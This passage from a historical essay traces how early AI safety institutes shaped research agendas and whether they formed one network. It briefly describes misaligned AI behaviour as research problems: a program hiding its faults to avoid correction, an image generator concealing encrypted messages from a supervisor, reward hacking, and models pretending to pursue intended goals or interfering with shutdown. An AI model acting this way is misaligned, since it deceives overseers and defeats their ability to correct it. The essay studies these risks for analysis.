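| Conservative concepts | A program that should make screwdrivers makes tiny ones because they are cheaper | None |
| Impact measures | A program that should build a house strips the neighbours' houses for materials | Negative side effects |
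| Mild optimisation | A program that should make a certain number of paperclips makes as many as it can, to be on the safe side | None |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A program hides its faults so that nobody will correct them | None |

Taylor and her co-authors called the tank story a parable, but Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his laboratory. A program there had learned to recognise types of bug from the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, because somebody had prepared the slides for different types on different days.

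The two groups differed most over how good a solution had to be. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that researchers could test immediately and improve. Taylor and colleagues rejected any method that would predictably fail once the system became much more intelligent. They had in mind guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain time.

This affected how each group saw oversight. Amodei and his co-authors thought the main difficulty was that people have limited time to supervise a system. MIRI's researchers worried that a system might deceive even an attentive supervisor. For example, a program that makes pictures of cats could hide an encrypted message in tiny variations of colour. A supervisor without the key couldn't distinguish the message from random noise, however intelligent they were.

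MIRI's proposal for mild optimisation shows what the institute could contribute to machine learning. Bostrom had suggested an agent that settles for a good enough result, but the first good enough plan it finds may be an extreme one. Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which chooses at random from, for example, the best 1% of its possible actions. Any single action is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the agent chose at random from all of them. If a purely random action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The weakness is that somebody has to find a set of actions in which a random choice is nearly always safe but the best 1% usually achieve the goal.

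### What researchers kept and what they dropped

Two of MIRI's original problems can be followed through all four documents.

| Document | Shutdown or correction | Goals that people specify wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | A topic of its own. The agent should reason as if it may be dangerously flawed | "Value learning". An AI that should cure cancer kidnaps people to experiment on |
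| Russell and colleagues, first version 2015 | Part of "control", alongside cars that return control to a driver | Part of "validity". A vacuum cleaner dumps dirt in order to collect it again |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | A remark in brackets in the section on side effects | "Reward hacking" and "negative side effects". A cleaning robot closes its eyes or breaks a vase |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Part of "averting instrumental incentives", with deception and the pursuit of resources | Several topics, including environmental goals and conservative concepts |

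Everyone kept the problem of wrongly specified goals, but the examples became less dramatic. They went from an AI that kidnaps people, which is a reason to worry about superintelligence, to a robot that closes its eyes, a fault that a programmer might find in ordinary work. The logic is the same, but readers could work on the robot without believing in superintelligence.

Shutdown received much less attention. Amodei and his co-authors called it "an interesting problem in its own right" but did not pursue it. They cited Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions and a Berkeley paper about an off switch, but not MIRI's *Corrigibility*. One likely reason they left the problem aside is that no learning program in 2016 understood that it had an off switch, so shutdown was hard to study with the kind of experiment they wanted.

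Neither of the 2016 lists includes world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection as a separate topic. Amodei and his co-authors also set aside most of the 2015 document's social questions. They described privacy, fairness, security and economic policy as important related subjects but limited their paper to accidents.

MIRI's wording changed too. When Soares and Fallenstein revised the 2014 agenda as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they replaced "superintelligence" in the title with "machine intelligence". The technical programme changed less than the title, and MIRI continued it alongside the new agenda.

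The first MIRI agenda and *Concrete Problems* use the same example to support different kinds of research. Researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing could never be enough and that people needed a formal understanding of why a system would behave well. Amodei and his co-authors listed the radio as a case of reward hacking and suggested ways to produce more such cases in the laboratory.

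### How much of this did the institutes cause?

The institutes' influence is clearest in the 2015 document. Dewey worked at FHI, Tegmark ran FLI, and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI gave feedback. People at the Puerto Rico conference contributed to the draft. These connections probably explain why all six of MIRI's topics reappeared in print within a year, with references to MIRI's reports.

Russell could have come up with much of the rest without any of them. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Norvig included the question "What if we succeed?" and is the source of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner. He had suggested in 1998 that a machine could infer someone's goals from their behaviour, and he developed the idea in 2000 with Andrew Ng, who later dismissed fears of evil AI. Without MIRI, Russell would probably still have written about specifying goals, but he would have been much less likely to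 include logical uncertainty or proofs about self-modifying machines.

*Concrete Problems* is a harder case. Three of its six authors, Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano, had long been in contact with MIRI. An FLI grant supported Christiano while he worked on the paper. Its acknowledgements list 29 people, including Taylor of MIRI, Toby Ord of FHI and Victoria Krakovna of FLI.

However, the same acknowledgements include many people from Google and OpenAI, and only about 14 of the paper's 170 references are to work by people from MIRI or FHI. Amodei and his co-authors described both institutes as part of a "futurist community" and said that MIRI worked at "a more philosophical level". They said that two informal essays, one by Steinhardt and one by Christiano, had inspired parts of the paper. Both men had thought about MIRI's arguments for years, but Steinhardt had rejected much of its approach.

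The five problems also differed in how much earlier research there was on them. Amodei and his co-authors reported a lot of machine learning work on safe exploration and distributional shift, so these would probably have been on any such list. They found much less on side effects and reward hacking. They credited Armstrong of FHI with an informal version of the side effects problem, and cited two papers by Dewey in their section on reward hacking. If the institutes influenced the list, it was most likely on these two problems. But the idea of reward hacking came partly from economics and from companies' experience with online advertising.

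Deep learning gave researchers a reason to care about safety that didn't depend on the institutes. Programs had learned to play Atari games and Go by trial and error, and some had found glitches that let them win without playing properly. Amodei and his co-authors expected such faults to matter more as programs acted in more complicated settings and with less supervision. Four of the six worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, whose products would need to be reliable whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. These companies would have had to fix such faults anyway, but they could have treated each one as a separate bug, an approach *Concrete Problems* specifically argued against.

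Machine learning researchers also influenced MIRI. Taylor and her co-authors thanked Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for "seeding many of the initial ideas" in MIRI's machine learning agenda. The overlap between the two 2016 lists is therefore poor evidence that MIRI shaped machine learning research, since at least some of it came from these researchers' influence on MIRI.

In their history of the field, Burden et al. write that *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning together attracted researchers and money. They add that deep learning also gave people a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, which led to more experiments in a field that had been largely theoretical before 2014. Burden worked at Cambridge, and CSER co-founder Rees co-edited the book containing the history, so Burden et al. might be inclined to give the institutes too much credit.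 That makes their emphasis on deep learning more convincing. But the two causes arrived within a couple of years of each other, so the order of events can't separate their effects.

The institutes probably led researchers to ask general questions about safety some years earlier than they otherwise would have. The researchers then chose the questions they could study with the systems they had. The problems most distinctive of MIRI fared worst, which suggests that the institutes were not the main influence on research agendas. Deep learning was probably not the only influence either, since many people with links to MIRI, FHI and FLI worked on the first lists of safety problems.

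### What became of the problems

The list in *Concrete Problems* was still in use in 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* introduced AI safety with it and a 2022 list by Hendrycks and colleagues that added monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original definitions with real cases and looked for difficulties that existing frameworks did not cover well. Wrongly specified goals, the problem that all four agendas shared, now usually come under "outer alignment", which Burden et al. describe as the lack of training methods that reward the behaviour people want. They distinguish this from "inner alignment", the danger that a system trained with a good objective learns a different goal and only pretends to pursue the intended one. None of the four agendas listed that as a separate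 problem. Shutdown has become easier to study, because researchers can now give a language model a task and see whether it interferes when they try to switch it off.

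## Were these four positions or one network?

A few people founded, funded, staffed or advised several of the four institutes, and many of the people involved had known one another for years, so the institutes may not each have had a position of their own. If the institutes mostly agreed and divided the work between them, some apparent differences of opinion only reflected the different work each one did.

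Whether the four institutes reached their views independently affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any careful group has a 70% chance of being right about whether AI is seriously dangerous, and that an observer initially considers either answer equally likely. If four groups reach the same answer independently, the odds in its favour are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. If three of them copied the fourth, the probability is only 70%.

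### Shared people, money and forums

| Person or donor | MIRI | FHI | CSER | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Donor | Discussed AI with Bostrom | Co-founder and early funder | Co-founder, paid for the first conference |
| Nick Bostrom | Wrote with Yudkowsky | Founder | Adviser | Adviser, led the project with the largest grant |
| Max Tegmark | – | Wrote with Bostrom | – | Co-founder and president |
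| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | – | Administrator | Founding executive director | – |
| Carl Shulman | Research fellow | Researcher | – | – |
| Daniel Dewey | – | Researcher | – | Helped to run the grant competition |
| Elon Musk, through FLI | Two grants | Two grants, one shared with CSER | One grant, shared with FHI | $10m donation |
| Open Philanthropy, to 2017 | $4.25m | £1.6m | – | $1.2m |

Tallinn had the most connections. In the winter of 2010–11, before he co-founded CSER and FLI, he and another donor offered to match gifts to MIRI up to a total of $125,000.

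Ó hÉigeartaigh was the closest link between FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. Sandberg credits him with making CSER a reality, and jokes that only he could work on the bus between the two cities. Sandberg calls FHI and CSER "sibling institutes" that took different directions but benefited from each other's approaches.

Tegmark and Bostrom published a short paper together in *Nature* in 2005, more than eight years before FLI began, about disasters that could destroy the Earth or a whole region of space. The Earth's long survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody is left on a destroyed planet to notice, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If disasters that permanently sterilise regions of space were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before the destruction spread. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this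 they calculated that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years. The paper shows that they shared a way of thinking about risk, but it was not about AI and does not show that they agreed on that subject.

The institutes also shared an online community. FHI helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. LessWrong grew out of that blog, and MIRI later found many of its researchers there. Hawking and the geneticist George Church advised both CSER and FLI. *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's sketch from about 2013, welcomed the newer institutes as friendly rivals to MIRI and said FHI's work surpassed MIRI's in some ways.

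The evidence from funding is more mixed. Private individuals gave FHI only about £760,000 before 2016, much less than it received from the Martin School, so nobody in this circle could have dictated its views by threatening to stop donating. Open Philanthropy became a major funder of both FHI and MIRI only at the end of the period. It supported MIRI partly because MIRI's views were unusual, so a shared funder can increase the variety of opinion.

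### What Tallinn valued in MIRI

In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Tallinn to ask about MIRI's work, and Amodei joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn continued the discussion by email until late June, then agreed to publish the exchange. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn admitted that he knew little about MIRI's research output. He thought MIRI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which the AI developers he had spoken to didn't necessarily know about. He wanted more practical tools, such as tripwires to shut down a misbehaving AI.

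Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient looks for a cure even if it may be too early to find one. Karnofsky suggested that MIRI prove its abilities by selling products such as translation software, but Tallinn thought this was like asking for a cure that also worked in some other field.

He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that the obvious way to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought people who understood so little about bombs had no useful advice for the bomb squad.

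Most of the emails were about an early version of Karnofsky's "tool" AI, a program that would only predict and recommend. Tallinn argued that somebody could easily turn such a program into an agent by adding a short loop that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried out the answer. One query might be which data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky was more worried that a person would use the tool to take over the world, and he didn't think research on Friendly AI would prevent that.

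Tallinn finally summarised Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that three claims were all true: the first general AI would be a tool, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10% because so many things had to be true.

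If the claims are independent, each has to be about 99.7% likely for there to be a 99% chance that all three are true. Tallinn was right that this is very demanding. But the same reasoning also counts against confident predictions of catastrophe, which require several steps too, and FHI's researchers used it to arrive at 10–20%.

Tallinn treated MIRI and FHI as parts of one discussion. He hoped to try out Karnofsky's arguments on Bostrom, and he borrowed a classification of AI systems from Bostrom's unfinished book. To argue that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, he quoted a Google researcher who had said so at FHI's conference in Oxford.

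Tallinn told Karnofsky that the world needed "a diversity of research teams and tactics", and that he knew of only two to five groups that took safety seriously. Within three years he had helped to found two more. This suggests that he deliberately paid for some of the variety among the four groups. However, he wanted different tactics against a danger he already believed in, not groups that might conclude it wasn't real.

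### Critics who see one culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argued that these practices had merged several overlapping communities, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, into one.

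Their description fits LessWrong well, but later events prompted the study. Ahmed said in an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that the team began the study because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money into the field in 2022. His foundation's prize competitions and large grants came too late to explain what the institutes believed in 2012.

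Ahmed also recalled meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas. Some professors treated a grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation as ordinary research money. People can therefore belong to the network without sharing its beliefs, so their connections are a poor guide to their opinions.

AI safety's conferences, forums and ways of recruiting students don't show that its claims are false, since most research fields have them. The more serious worry is that people inside the network checked one another's claims, but few outsiders checked them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and so lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems. This criticism applies more to MIRI than to FHI and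 CSER, which were based at universities.

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the organisations and donors, describes MIRI and FHI as products of a single culture. In their account, this culture began with transhumanism, the hope that technology will take people beyond the present human condition, and later absorbed LessWrong's interest in rationality and effective altruism. They write that both institutes believed that aligning a very capable AI would be extremely hard and that AI progress would probably accelerate sharply at some point. They also report that few people at either institute had a background in technical AI research.

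The groups' connections extended into industry. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor at the time and became DeepMind's first investor.

Campos and Schiff are probably right about the shared origins, though they date FHI's founding two years too early and *Superintelligence* one year too early. They make the two institutes sound more alike than they were on the speed of progress, since FHI's staff had given quite different odds of an intelligence explosion. They also repeat the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", from Lazar and Nelson's *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*

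The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader claim about seven related ideologies, for which they coined the label "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their 2024 paper as an answer to why companies want to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

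Their evidence is mainly historical, including who belonged to which movement and who influenced whom. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do. Torres thought almost nobody would be talking about general AI today without the ideologies. DeepMind's founders, for example, had been involved with these ideas before they started the company.

That last claim seems too strong. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the success of deep learning would probably have led people to ask how capable machines could become anyway. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. One reason to doubt it is that some people are racing to build superintelligence, while Yudkowsky, who shares their background, wants to stop them. Torres spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, and then became one of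 its fiercest critics.

The label also fits the four institutes unevenly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom met among transhumanists, and FHI began with research on human enhancement. The label fits CSER much less well, because Rees was sceptical of the best-known writers on the singularity and little of the centre's early work concerned AI.

The papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors said that earlier reviewers had called some of the papers too negative or too general about people, which the editors took as pressure not to discuss power. Those reviewers may have been protecting their field, or their criticism may have been fair. Either way, by reviewing one another's work, the critics had partly adopted the arrangement they objected to in AI safety.

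Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER criticised the field from within in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They examined the field's main texts and argued that it had been shaped by a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. They objected that most people don't hold these values, and that researchers had built them into the definition of the problem.

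If humanity lived comfortably on Earth for a million years but never developed technology much further, the lost potential could make this an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even though nobody died early. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are best.

The case for working on AI risk doesn't need the disputed values, since it can rest on protecting people alive today. But those values affect how much to spend on AI compared with, for example, a disease that kills a million people a year. Cremer and Kemp's objection is therefore stronger against Bostrom's case for priority than against MIRI's fear of AI.

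In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that people in the community praised and agreed with such complaints but did little about them, while personal connections and a growing party line influenced which ideas succeeded. Cremer described this as developing over "recent years", so it is weak evidence about the period before 2018. Two researchers from Oxford and Cambridge also published a forceful attack on their own field's assumptions, which would be surprising in a complete monoculture.

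### What insiders disagreed about

The FHI researcher who recalled the 10–20% estimate in 2012 also disagreed with MIRI about what to do. Since a Friendly AI probably wouldn't be ready in time, the researcher wanted to steer AI projects towards "oracles", systems that only answer questions. People could then experiment with a very capable system while they still had a chance to correct their mistakes.

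Others in the same exchange thought this might make things worse, because an oracle is a short step from a dangerous agent and developers who followed guidelines for oracles might believe they had solved the safety problem. The researcher answered that just getting developers to admit there might be a problem was over 90% of the battle.

The disagreement was real, since the two sides expected different things to happen, and it had led to a division of labour. The researcher hadn't tried hard to settle it, because even if MIRI was right, it was useful for somebody to explore the alternatives.

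Such a choice can make sense even for someone who agrees with MIRI. Suppose the first group to work on Friendly AI lowers the risk by ten percentage points, a second group lowers it by only two more, and a group working on oracles lowers it by five. If MIRI is already working on Friendly AI, someone who accepts these numbers should still choose oracles. An institute's choice of work is therefore weak evidence of what its staff believe, and their direct answers to the same question are much better evidence.

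Later interviews suggest that people in a field can share sources and still disagree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven largely expected the first human-level AI to resemble existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean concluded that the field was more split than outsiders might think.

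Yet eight of the 17 called the field too insular, and four thought its members relied too much on a few leading figures. Nine complained of too much theoretical argument, particularly from Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. McLean had chosen people partly for their variety of opinion, which probably exaggerated the disagreements. Nobody from MIRI was available, so some of the largest disagreements may be missing.

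### Disagreement or division of labour?

MIRI and FHI disagreed about the probability of catastrophe. Their staff gave different answers to the same question, which a division of labor doesn't explain.

The difference in tone between MIRI and FLI was largely a division of labour. Tallinn had compared AI to a terminal disease in 2011, but in 2015 he paid for the conference that produced FLI's mild open letter. Sandberg, who feared superintelligence, also signed it. Many other signatories were less worried, but they were the people FLI wanted to reach, not its founders.

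MIRI's record on governance fits a change of mind better than an agreed division of labour in which it left policy to others. Yudkowsky doubted that governments could cope with AI, so he would have had little reason to work on policy even if FHI hadn't existed. MIRI started its own governance programme after policymakers proved more receptive than it had expected, even though an experienced team from Oxford was already at work.

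Researchers did disagree over mathematics and experiments, but not strictly along institutional lines. MIRI had two technical agendas by the end of 2016, and FHI's researchers both proved theorems and trained programs. Part of the disagreement was about timing. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, told McLean that theory had been the best option when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to test, but that experiments were now more useful.

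CSER studied a broad range of dangers partly because Rees worried about many besides AI, and partly because the new Leverhulme centre took over some of Cambridge's AI work. At FHI, the lower estimates of AI risk made it more reasonable to keep studying other dangers, but Bostrom studied them even though he feared superintelligence most.

None of the four institutes assigned anyone to argue that the danger was small. Hanson came closest to arguing this, but his dispute with Yudkowsky was mainly about how suddenly AI would advance. FLI paid Steunebrink to pursue an alternative to MIRI's methods, not to question whether the problem existed. The most persistent challenges to the institutes' shared premise came from outsiders such as Karnofsky and Ng.
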